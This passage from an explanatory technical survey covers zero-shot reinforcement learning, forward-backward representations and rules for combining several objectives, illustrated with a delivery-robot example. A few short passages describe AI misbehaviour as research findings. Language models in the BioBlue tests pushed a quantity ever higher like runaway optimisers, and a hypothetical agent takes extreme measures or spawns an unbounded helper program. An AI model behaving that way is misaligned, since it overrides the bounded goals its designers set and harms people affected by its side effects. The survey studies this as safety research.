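Flipping alone roughly matched forward planning, and mixing the two did best. Ren and colleagues report that mixing gained 4–24% over forward planning. In their detailed results, the gain ranges from 3 to 17.5 percentage points, excluding one setting where every method scored close to 100%. Some of the gain comes from variety, because a model that keeps making one mistake in the original puzzle may avoid it in the flipped one. With only one attempt at the block puzzles, mixing did slightly worse than forward planning.

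Flipping works only if every action can be undone, which is true of stacking blocks but not of sending an email. It also works less well when the goal is vague. In the block puzzles, the description of the start covers every block, but the goal may be only that red is on orange, so the model has to invent the rest of the goal before it can start from there. In networks with one-way links, the model sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the links.

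The models in these tests were GPT-4o and two older ones, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Some newer evidence suggests that training can improve backward reasoning. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model trained to reason backward when a problem suits it. This model did better than forward-only models on several sets of mathematics problems and gave shorter answers. Without such training, models still seem to favour reasoning forward. According to *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), language models usually predict text more easily from left to right, though backward chaining sometimes works better than forward deduction.

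Language models may also plan backward without writing a plan down. A model composing a rhyme can settle on the last word early and choose the words before it to fit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts this as planning only if the model's internal representation of the planned word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. Being able to read the future word from the model's internals is not enough. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and question answering. Altering the internal representation changed both the target word and the words leading up to it. However, choosing a few words to fit a rhyme is much easier than solving a block puzzle.

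### Learning where actions lead before knowing the objective

Backward induction and goal regression both need the objective from the start. If the designer changes the rewards, the agent has to solve the Bellman equation again. Reinforcement learning researchers have found a way to do most of the computation before anyone chooses an objective.

It starts with the *successor measure*, which gives the number of times an agent can expect to visit each state after taking an action and then following a given policy. Later visits count for less:

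M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s′ after t + 1 steps), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the action's value is a weighted sum of these visits:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

The rewards r appear only in the second formula. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that this separates how the world behaves from the agent's goal. An agent that knows M can re-evaluate the same policy under new rewards with a little arithmetic.

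Finding the best policy for the new rewards is harder, because each policy has its own M. A full table of visits would also be far too big for most problems. The *forward-backward representation*, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, deals with both problems by learning two functions whose outputs are short lists of numbers, or vectors. F(s, a, z) summarises where an action leads, and B(s′) summarises a state as a destination. Together they approximate the visits:

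M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent is in state s′. The vector z stands for an objective. To find it, the agent multiplies each state's B by the reward there and averages over the training data:

z = E[B(s)r(s)]

The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. The scoring begins with outcomes because the rewards attached to destinations determine z before the agent compares any actions, although "backward" does not mean that B steps back through time.

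### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each of the robot's trips ends at either the mail desk or the charger, and each place makes up half the training data. Let B(desk) = (2, 0) and B(charger) = (0, 2). Trips by the main corridor end at the desk 90% of the time and trips by the side corridor 40%, so the corridors' F vectors are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). The predicted chance of reaching the desk by the main corridor is then (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) × ½ = 0.9, which matches the 90% above.

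On a normal day, reaching the desk is worth 10 and reaching the charger is worth nothing, so

z = ½ × 10 × (2, 0) + ½ × 0 × (0, 2) = (10, 0)

When the battery is low, the desk is worth 2 and the charger 8, which gives z = (2, 8).

| Action | F | Value on a normal day, z = (10, 0) | Value with a low battery, z = (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | 2.6 |
| Side corridor | (0.4, 0.6) | 4 | 5.6 |

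The robot switches corridors without learning anything new about the building. Only z has changed.

F doesn't depend on z in this example because the robot makes only one choice. In the lift tree it would, because pressing the button leads to different places under different objectives. If the lift is broken, the robot waits under an objective that favours waiting and turns back under one that favours speed. F is hard to learn because it has to be right for every z.

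An agent can learn F and B without any rewards, from recordings of which states followed which actions. Visits satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the expected visits to a state after an action equal the chance of landing there at the next step, plus γ times the visits to it expected from wherever the agent lands. Training draws many values of z at random and adjusts F and B to reduce the error in this equation. Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B match the visits exactly for every z, the resulting policy is the best possible for any reward.

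### From test problems to humanoid robots

In practice the match is only approximate. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) tested the method on 13 simulated tasks. With good training data, the method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the same data with each task's rewards.

Controlling a humanoid body is much harder because most random movements end in a fall. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) so combined the method with about 29 hours of recorded human motion, which steered a simulated humanoid towards human-like movement. The model averaged 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each reward, across 45 rewards it had not trained on. A larger version reached 72%. A planner using an exact simulator scored about 18% higher than the smaller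 model, but it took at least 30 minutes per episode, while the smaller model took 12 seconds.

Scores alone give an incomplete picture of the results. Fifty people who compared video clips judged that the general model and the specially trained agents completed the reward tasks about equally often, but they found the general model more human-like in 83% of cases. The rewards did not specify how the movement should look, and the recorded motion partly made up for that.

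In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1. One trained model could walk at a requested speed, crouch, sit or raise its arms, depending on the reward. Adding the reward for raising the arms to the one for walking backward made the robot do both. This is easy because the z for a sum of rewards is the sum of their z vectors, up to rescaling.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added depth cameras so that the robot could cross rough ground. B receives no information about terrain, so a given reward produces the same z everywhere, and the policy adapts the robot's movements to the ground ahead. With z alone, the robot could keep making the right movements while drifting off course or stepping in place in front of an obstacle, so Wang and colleagues gave it separate instructions for heading and speed.

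### Where the scores go wrong

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The agent may estimate z badly, the vectors may be too short to express the reward, or F and B may be inaccurate.

In BFM-Zero, a bad estimate of z can arise because the robot's software calculates z from a random sample of stored states. Repeating the calculation can therefore produce different behaviour, and for one simulated reward, a few of the samples led to very poor performance. Tasks set by rewards also suffered most when Li, Luo and colleagues replaced an idealised model with one suitable for a real robot, with performance falling by about 26%, compared with 11% for reaching poses and 2% for following motions.

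If the vectors are too short, part of an objective can be lost. Suppose the robot's building also has a fire exit, each of the three places makes up a third of the training data, and a separate action leads to each place. Vectors of two numbers can't fully distinguish three places. One of the best possible approximations sets B(desk) = (3, 0) and gives the charger and the fire exit the same vector, (0, 3). Now suppose the reward is 2 for the desk, 8 for the charger and −8 for the fire exit, which the robot must not block. The last two rewards cancel, z comes out as (2, 0), and the robot heads for the desk even though its battery is low. It also gives going to the charger and blocking the exit the same score, 0. If a designer adds a penalty later, the agent's scores may not reflect it.

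*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this problem is general. To be perfectly accurate for every reward, the vectors need at least one entry per state–action pair, which means at least 400 entries for the robot on the ten-by-ten grid. With shorter vectors, the error in an action's value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses the same kind of z to steer a search for many different behaviours. The error in its shortcut grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the model's features can't express.

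F and B are also hard to learn because the policy depends on F, and F has to predict what that policy will do. The usual proof that repeated use of the Bellman equation converges does not cover this circular case, and whether the method reliably converges is an open question. In a test with only three states, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach found that it had not reached the right answer after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns where actions lead under the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once, which may not be enough to reach the best policy. This version converged within 40,000 steps and outscored the original in eight of ten groups of larger tasks, though most of the gains were small.

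Other errors come from the training data. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that trained models often predicted enormous or negative values for expected visits, which can never be negative. They blame networks that can't capture enough detail and guesses about actions that never appear in the data. Drawing z at random during training also wastes effort, because most random objectives barely distinguish between the things an agent can do. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, drew objectives from recorded behaviour instead and raised performance by 20% on average.

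Some aims are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. If the rewards for the two actions differ, the agent always takes the better one. If they are equal, every mixture scores the same, so the rewards don't favor an even split. Bagatella and colleagues add a bonus for randomness during training so that the model also learns policies that mix actions, then search among these for the one that best fits the aim.

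## Combining the scores for several objectives

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel across a busy building, and its designer has given it two objectives, speed and safety. The robot's world model has predicted where three routes lead, and each route has a score for each objective:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, straight through the crowded lobby | 10 | 0 |
| B, along a side corridor | 4 | 4 |
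| C, around the outside of the building | 0 | 10 |

All three routes are *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fourth route scoring (3, 4) would not be Pareto optimal, because B is faster and just as safe. The robot could discard that route without knowing how much speed matters compared with safety, but it needs a combining rule to choose among A, B and C. No rule can account for an objective that nobody scored, a problem discussed in "When agents pursue the score instead of the goal".

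### Weighted sums

The commonest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

combined score = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

Route A gets 10w, route C gets 10(1 − w), and route B gets 4 whatever the weight is. A scores at least 5 when w is at least ½, and C scores more than 5 when w is below ½, so no weighted sum picks B. If a designer raises w from 0 to 1, the robot takes C until w reaches ½ and then switches to A, rather than becoming gradually bolder.

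On a graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so no weighted sum of speed and safety can rank it first. The set of all Pareto-optimal options is the *Pareto front*, and options like B make up its non-convex part. Some researchers accept this limitation. In *LEMUR*, for example, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a set of policies with different weights so that people can choose among them, but they aim only for the part of the front that weighted sums can reach.

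Weighted sums are popular because they are easy to compute and set a clear exchange rate between objectives. They also work with everything in the previous two sections. A weighted sum of returns equals the return from the same weighted sum of rewards, so the Bellman equation still applies.

The exchange rate is also the main weakness, because it stays the same however bad one of the scores gets. At equal weights, a dangerous route scoring (30, −15) would get 7.5 and beat B. The effect of the weights also depends on the units of the scores, so equal weights are never a neutral choice. At w = ½, A and C tie at 5, but if the designer switched to a finer safety scale that multiplied every safety score by ten, C would get 50 and A would still get 5.

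### Rules that choose the side corridor

Several other rules pick B:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| Safety of at least 3, then speed | fails | speed 4 | speed 0 | B |
| Maximin (the lower of the two scores) | 0 | 4 | 0 | B |
| Soft maximin | 2.40 | 3.22 | 2.40 | B |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 | B |
| Target of 5 for each, squared misses | −50 | −2 | −50 | B |

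They agree here, but for different reasons, and small changes to the example pull them apart.

**Thresholds and priority orders.** Under a strict priority order, the robot compares routes on safety first and uses speed only to break ties. It would choose C, and would give up any amount of speed for the slightest gain in safety. A threshold is less strict. The robot discards every route with a safety score below 3, then takes the fastest of the rest. People can often name the minimum they would accept even when they can't name an exchange rate, and no amount of speed can make up for falling below that minimum. But the choice depends on the threshold. Any threshold above 0 and up to 4 selects B, while a threshold of 5 selects C. With the threshold at 3, the robot rejects a route scoring (100, 2.9), and it prefers (4.1, 3) to (4, 4) because extra safety above the threshold doesn't count. Changing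 the units doesn't affect the choice as long as the designer converts the threshold too. If every way of finishing the job risks falling below the threshold, the robot may stop doing anything useful.

**Maximin** ranks each option by its worst score, so a high score on one objective can't compensate for a low score on another. A route scoring 100 for speed and 3.9 for safety loses to B, which scores 4 for both. The ranking also depends on the scales, because the rule compares speed scores directly with safety scores. If a new scale doubled every safety score, the first route's worst score would be 7.8 and B's would still be 4, so the first route would win. If every option scores 0 on one objective and above 0 on the others, all the options tie.

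The *Chebyshev rule* is related to maximin. It starts from an ideal point, here (10, 10), and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights it picks B, which falls short by 6 on each objective, while A and C each fall short by 10 on one objective.

**Soft maximin.** Rules of this kind bend each score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several. Their best performer uses

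f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

and adds up f(speed) and f(safety). Unlike strict maximin, it accepts the route scoring (100, 3.9), which gets 6.20 against 3.22 for B. It punishes losses severely. A safety score of −3 becomes −19.1, and the speed score would have to be almost 200 million to make up for it. But if the designer had used a safety scale ten times coarser, the same harm would score −0.3 and become −0.35, and a speed score of 0.42 would be enough. With this rule, a change of units can turn a near-absolute prohibition into a small fee.

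**Product.** Multiplying the scores favours balanced actions, and changing the units doesn't affect the ranking: multiplying every safety score by ten multiplies every product by ten. But the ranking does depend on where zero lies. If the designer adds 10 to every score, A and C get 20 × 10 = 200 and B gets 14 × 14 = 196, so B falls behind both. The rule also fails with negative scores, since (−5, −5) has a product of 25. The product is a reasonable choice when zero has a definite meaning. In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, for example, zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

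The sum, product and maximin rules are connected by one formula, the *α-fair* utility. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes α-fair utilities as a standard way to trade off fairness against efficiency. The formula adds up x¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α) over the objectives, where x is the score on each objective. At α = 0 this is a plain sum. As α approaches 1, it ranks options as the product does, and as α grows without limit, it ranks them as maximin does. Among the three routes, B wins once α passes about 0.24, so a slight preference for balance is enough to change the choice.

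**Target ranges.** Some objectives have a right amount, such as a room's temperature or a battery's charge. A *homeostatic* objective, named after the way bodies regulate themselves, penalises misses in either direction:

score = −Σ weight × (target − actual)²

Squaring penalises one large miss more than several small ones with the same total. Missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by 2 each gives a penalty of 8. The formula also penalises scores above the target, which is wrong for an objective where more is always better. With a target of 5 for each objective, a route scoring (9, 9) would get −32 and rank below B. Penalising only shortfalls would fix that. Units matter even more here than in a weighted sum, because multiplying a score and its target by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred.

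Target ranges appeal to some safety researchers because an agent that has reached its targets gains nothing by pushing further. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built eight test environments around such ideas, including bounded objectives and diminishing returns. One objection is that an agent told to have exactly 100 paperclips could still take extreme measures to make sure it has 100, or write a helper program that has no such limits. Supporters answer that an agent with many bounded objectives would also consider how the helper's side effects might harm its other objectives. This works only if those objectives cover whatever the helper might damage. The section "Choosing when the scores contain errors" discusses the related idea of aiming for any acceptable result.

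An agent may not respect a stated target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long text-based tasks that involved keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several objectives. It reports systematic failures in which the models pushed one quantity ever higher, like runaway optimisers.

### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between A and C. Its average scores are (5, 5), so the minimum of its averages is 5. But every actual trip scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the average of its minimums is 0. Route B scores 4 on both calculations, so the coin toss is better than B if the robot averages before combining the scores, and worse if it combines them first. With a weighted sum, the order doesn't matter, because the coin toss scores 5 either way at any weight.

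Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when to average outcomes before combining the objectives and when to combine first. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and average delay, so it should average first. A patient goes through a treatment once and gets a single outcome, so the treatment's planner should combine first. For the robot, averaging first is reasonable for wear on the floors, which adds up over hundreds of trips. Combining first makes more sense for collisions, because a person knocked over in the lobby gets no benefit from the trips on which the robot went around the building.

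Designers can also combine the scores even earlier, at every step, and then add up the results. Suppose the robot makes two trips in an episode. Taking A and then C gives totals of (10, 10), so the minimum is 10, while taking B twice gives (8, 8), so the minimum is 8. If the robot instead takes the minimum on each trip and then adds, A followed by C gets 0 and B twice gets 8. Mertens and colleagues recommend the step-by-step version for harms that happen all at once. Hitting an obstacle hard can injure someone, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one hard collision.

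These choices also affect which methods the agent can use. If only the episode's total counts, a robot should take C on its second trip if it took A on its first, and A if it took C. The right action then depends on both the robot's location and its scores so far. Backward induction, as the last section described it, ignores those scores. Designers can fix this by including the running totals in the state, but the number of states can grow enormously.

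An agent that averages first has to estimate average speed and safety from a limited number of trips. Each estimate is right on average, but the minimum of the two is too low on average. In the coin example, the minimum of the true averages is 5. A single trip gives an estimate of 0. Two trips give 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 2.5 on average, and four trips give about 3.1 on average.

Ganesh and Aggarwal study a similar bias in the direction training follows when the combining rule is a smooth curve. Earlier methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best policy, so halving the error took sixteen times as much data. They proved that a better estimator reduces this to about 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. This is the same rate as for a single objective. If the rule is smooth enough, the simple estimator achieves it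 too.

### Three workers and a toxic task

Some problems have effects on several timescales. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated work schedule in which three employees share three tasks for 30 days. The tasks have toxicity levels of 70, 25 and 10, and more skilled employees absorb less of the toxin. The scoring uses S-shaped curves to penalise doses above about 25 a day and about 400 a month.

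When the agent combined the scores day by day, it kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. The most skilled worker received a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. When the agent combined the scores over each month, it rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, though some daily doses went over the limit. When it averaged over many months before combining the scores, it protected two workers and gave the least skilled one most of the exposure.

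Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores together, hoping to satisfy all three. This agent sacrificed the least skilled worker even more. Multiplying the scores did not protect that worker because each score was itself a sum over the workers, so gains for two could offset harm to the third. An S-shaped curve also flattens out beyond the limit, so once a worker is far over it, further exposure barely changes the score. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, since no schedule keeps everyone safe. They ran each method only three times and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

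### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

There is a famous argument that a rational agent must use a weighted sum after all. John Harsanyi proved it in 1955 for a society made up of individuals, and it carries over to an agent with several objectives. It assumes three things:

- Each objective ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The agent's overall ranking does the same.
- If two gambles are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall.

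The overall utility is therefore a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities. If the agent must also prefer any option that is better for every objective, at least one weight must be positive. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

The coin toss between A and C shows that the assumptions rule out taking the minimum, whether the agent combines or averages first. If the scores are utilities, the coin toss is as good as a route certain to score (5, 5) on both speed and safety, so the last assumption makes the two options equally good overall. An agent that combines first, by taking the minimum, scores the coin toss at 0 and the certain route at 5, which violates that assumption. An agent that averages first and then takes the minimum gives both options 5, as required. But it scores A and C at 0 each and the coin toss at 5, and an agent that ranks gambles by expected utility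 can never prefer a gamble to both of its possible results.

People disagree about whether this counts against maximin or against the assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it can be better than simply giving it to either of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. His argument is stronger when the objectives stand for different people than when they stand for speed and floor wear.

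The theorem applies to utilities, which measure how good each score is by comparing it with gambles, but it is easy to misread as an instruction to add raw scores. Suppose the first few points on each scale matter most, so that a score of 4 is as good as a 63% chance of 10 and a 37% chance of 0. B's utilities are then about (6.3, 6.3), and a weighted sum picks B for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. So one way to get a compromise from a weighted sum is to convert the scores to utilities before adding them. Soft maximin does something similar when the robot applies its curve to each finished trip and then averages the results.

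### Objectives with different time preferences

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single choice. Silviu Pitis (2023) extended the analysis to agents that act over time and found a conflict when objectives have different discount rates.

Suppose a robot gives speed and safety equal weight, but its discount factor γ is 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for safety. In three steps it will have to choose between 10 points of speed and 4 points of safety. Now, the speed is worth 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25 and the safety 0.9³ × 4 ≈ 2.9, so the robot plans to choose safety. Three steps later, neither is discounted, so it chooses speed instead, even though it has learned nothing new.

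Pitis proved that no ordinary reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, can combine such objectives while satisfying a set of natural consistency conditions. A reward can satisfy them if its weights also depend on what has already happened, which requires storing one extra number per objective. In the example, the robot would record that speed's weight has shrunk to (0.5/0.9)³, or about 17% of safety's, and would stick to its plan. However, speed's weight keeps shrinking, so after enough steps speed hardly affects the robot's choices. If every objective has the same discount factor, the conflict disappears.

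### What ordinary rewards cannot express

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) asked which tasks a designer can express with a single reward of this ordinary kind. They found that a rule for combining several objectives can be expressed this way essentially only if it ranks policies by a weighted sum of their average returns. For other rules based on average returns, such as maximin or a threshold followed by a priority order, in general no single reward produces the same ranking.

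For example, maximin applied to averages ranks the coin toss above both A and C, which no agent that maximises expected reward can do, whatever the reward.

Skalse and Abate found that many kinds of risk aversion also can't be expressed as an ordinary reward. Neither can what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do, not just what it does. An example of a modal task is "always be able to get back to where you started".

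The results depend on what counts as a state. If the state includes the running totals, a designer can reproduce the combine-first version of maximin exactly by giving the whole reward at the end of the episode, equal to the minimum of the final totals. This doesn't work for the average-first version, because the averages are a property of the policy and can't be computed from any single episode.

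### Is a single reward enough?

These results bear on a dispute about how much a single number can express. *Reward is enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It argues that in a rich environment, pursuing even a simple reward takes many abilities. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger still needs to see, move, remember where it buried its nuts and cope with other squirrels. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness needs many abilities too. A good enough learner will acquire whatever abilities its reward requires, so each ability doesn't need a separate goal. On this view, a single number is general enough to represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

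Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that maximising reward may underlie intelligence, but that the reward can't always be a single number. They point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose urgency changes with circumstances. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt when people's priorities change, while an agent that has learned only the total has to learn again. They also argue that even if maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence, it would be a poor way to build it, because an agent that maximises one number carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

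The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where abilities come from, and their squirrel example isn't undermined by the fact that a single reward can't express some rankings of policies. Vamplew and colleagues are more concerned with what people should build. Skalse and Abate's results support Vamplew and colleagues on the narrower point that a single reward can't represent every trade-off. But separate objectives still need a rule for combining them, and a vector of rewards with a bad rule can be as dangerous as a bad single reward.

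Keeping objectives separate has practical advantages during training. In an example from Adikari and colleagues, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot arm placed an object correctly, but only experts can judge whether its grip will cause wear or danger over time. If all their judgements were combined into one reward, the operators' could outweigh the experts'. LEMUR trains a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, and the weights then set how much each teacher's model counts. On simulated walking, landing and drawer-closing tasks, this worked better than merging the teachers' conflicting feedback into one reward.

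### Comparing the rules in small test worlds

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested whether weighted sums miss compromises in practice as they do in theory. In their first environment, a submarine hunts for treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. It has ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs between treasure and time, and the middle ones are like route B. They trained agents with a weighted sum and with the Chebyshev rule, using eleven different weightings for each. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once and doesn't need weights. They repeated everything ten times.

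| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The eleven weighted sums found only two of the ten solutions, the extremes, just as the robot finds only A and C. This failure barely shows up in hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of outcomes a set of solutions covers, because those two solutions alone reach 97% of the maximum.

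The Chebyshev rule can pick B in the three-route example, so something else must explain its poor result. Shah and Jeewa saw both rules find solutions during training and later lose them, and suspect that the rules favour some regions of the Pareto front. The agents also apply the rule to estimated action values at every step, which does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy.

In a second environment, with three objectives and 64 weightings per rule, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. It found 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9 according to the results table, or 14 to 11 according to the paper's text, and its hypervolume was 71.4 compared with 49. A rule's ability to reach every trade-off in principle is therefore a poor guide to how many it will find. The true front is unknown for this environment, which was too large for Pareto Q-learning.

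Smith and colleagues compared their soft maximin with a weighted sum and a tuned threshold rule on four tiny grid worlds. In two of them, the agent carries bottles and may drop some. Dropped bottles break in one world and can be picked up again in the other. In the third world, the agent should close doors behind it, and in the fourth, Sokoban, it should avoid getting a box stuck in a corner. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table shows average scores during training, which matter if an agent has to learn in the real world and its mistakes do damage.

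| Task | Weighted sum | Threshold | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 |

Soft maximin did best on two tasks but failed badly on Sokoban. After training, the threshold rule and the best of the new functions performed almost equally well. The agent learned more slowly with the threshold rule because it made little progress on its main task while it was still learning to meet the safety threshold.

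Soft maximin failed on Sokoban largely because of the scale of the safety scores. When Smith and colleagues multiplied those scores by 10, soft maximin's result rose from −10.3 to 10.9, slightly above the threshold rule's. On the breakable bottles, however, multiplying the safety scores by 100 lowered its result from 6.5 to −3.5. The threshold rule is also sensitive to scale. With safety scores ten times smaller, its result on Sokoban fell to −15.0, presumably because its threshold no longer matched the scale.

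Smith and colleagues also tried squaring the safety penalties, as a target-range rule does. This did about as badly as the weighted sum, or slightly worse, on three of the four tasks, and about as well on the unbreakable bottles. This may be because squaring leaves a penalty of 1 unchanged. The squared rule also reached 10.9 on Sokoban when the safety scores were ten times larger.

The order of operations also mattered. Soft maximin did well on the breakable bottles when Smith and colleagues applied its curve to action values, which already add up the expected future rewards, but it lost that advantage when they applied it to each reward as it arrived.

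All these comparisons use a weighted combination of the task score and the safety score to measure performance, with one unit of safety worth between 10 and 50 units of the task. Smith and colleagues call this choice of weights arbitrary, and different weights could produce a different winner.

### When training on one objective harms another

Developers of language models face the same problem when they want answers that are correct, short and clear. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine existing methods of combining several objectives in the grader's score, and one of their own, on small open-weight models.

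On a set of mathematics problems, Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ended with 53.5% of its answers right when trained on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of accuracy, brevity and clarity. Some decline is normal in this kind of training, but accuracy fell 14 percentage points from its peak with the weighted sum, compared with 6 points when the model trained on accuracy alone.

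Similar failures occurred on other tasks. One model learned to shorten its programs from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests dropped from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, which is easy for very short summaries, but covered almost none of it.

Lu and Jiang derived a formula for how one small training step changes an objective:

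change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance(that objective's score, the combined score)

The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a robot in training still picks routes A, B and C equally often, so it averages 4.67 on each objective. With equal weights, the routes' combined scores are 5, 4 and 5. Both covariances are slightly positive, about 0.2, and training raises both averages towards 5 as the robot stops choosing B. If speed's weight is 0.6, the combined scores are 6, 4 and 4. The covariance is then 3.6 for speed and −3.1 for safety, so training raises the average combined score but lowers the average safety score.

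The formula predicts only the next training step, and its predictions don't always hold over a whole run. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance for 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended slightly lower while compliance with the stated constraints improved. But in the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative.

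Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks each objective's covariance and raises the objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, COVER raised final accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.8% to 43.5% but made the answers somewhat longer. Two older methods ended with similar accuracy, but their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's. COVER did not prevent the summaries from collapsing.

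The choice of model mattered at least as much as the combining method. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, and only the weighted sum caused interference. The 8-billion-parameter version also improved on all three, while two other models of similar size lost accuracy. Lu and Jiang suggest that training stalls more easily when a model rarely produces the best answer initially. A combining rule that works on one model may therefore need retesting on another.

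## Choosing when the scores contain errors

An agent has only estimates of how good its actions are, and picking the highest score favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so an agent that trusts its top score expects a gain it won't get. With a hundred actions, the highest score averages about 2.5.

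Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It helps explain why the Diplomacy agent's predicted gains kept rising with more candidates while its real gains did not. The effect is weaker when the actions' true values differ. A 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the top score is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the excess falls to 0.54, and the best option gets the top score 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the excess is 0.21, and the best option gets the top score 92% of the time.

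The choice may still be sensible. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast of its outcome. But in a decision tree, an over-optimistic forecast can affect earlier choices. Suppose waiting at a broken lift and turning back were both worth 5 to the delivery robot, and its estimate of each had an error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate would average 5.56, and backward induction would pass that figure up the tree and overrate the lift by about 0.17. The stairs involve no later choice, so their score would not be inflated in this way.

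### Pulling the scores back

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the agent would have expected before scoring the action. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

corrected score = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (score − prior mean)

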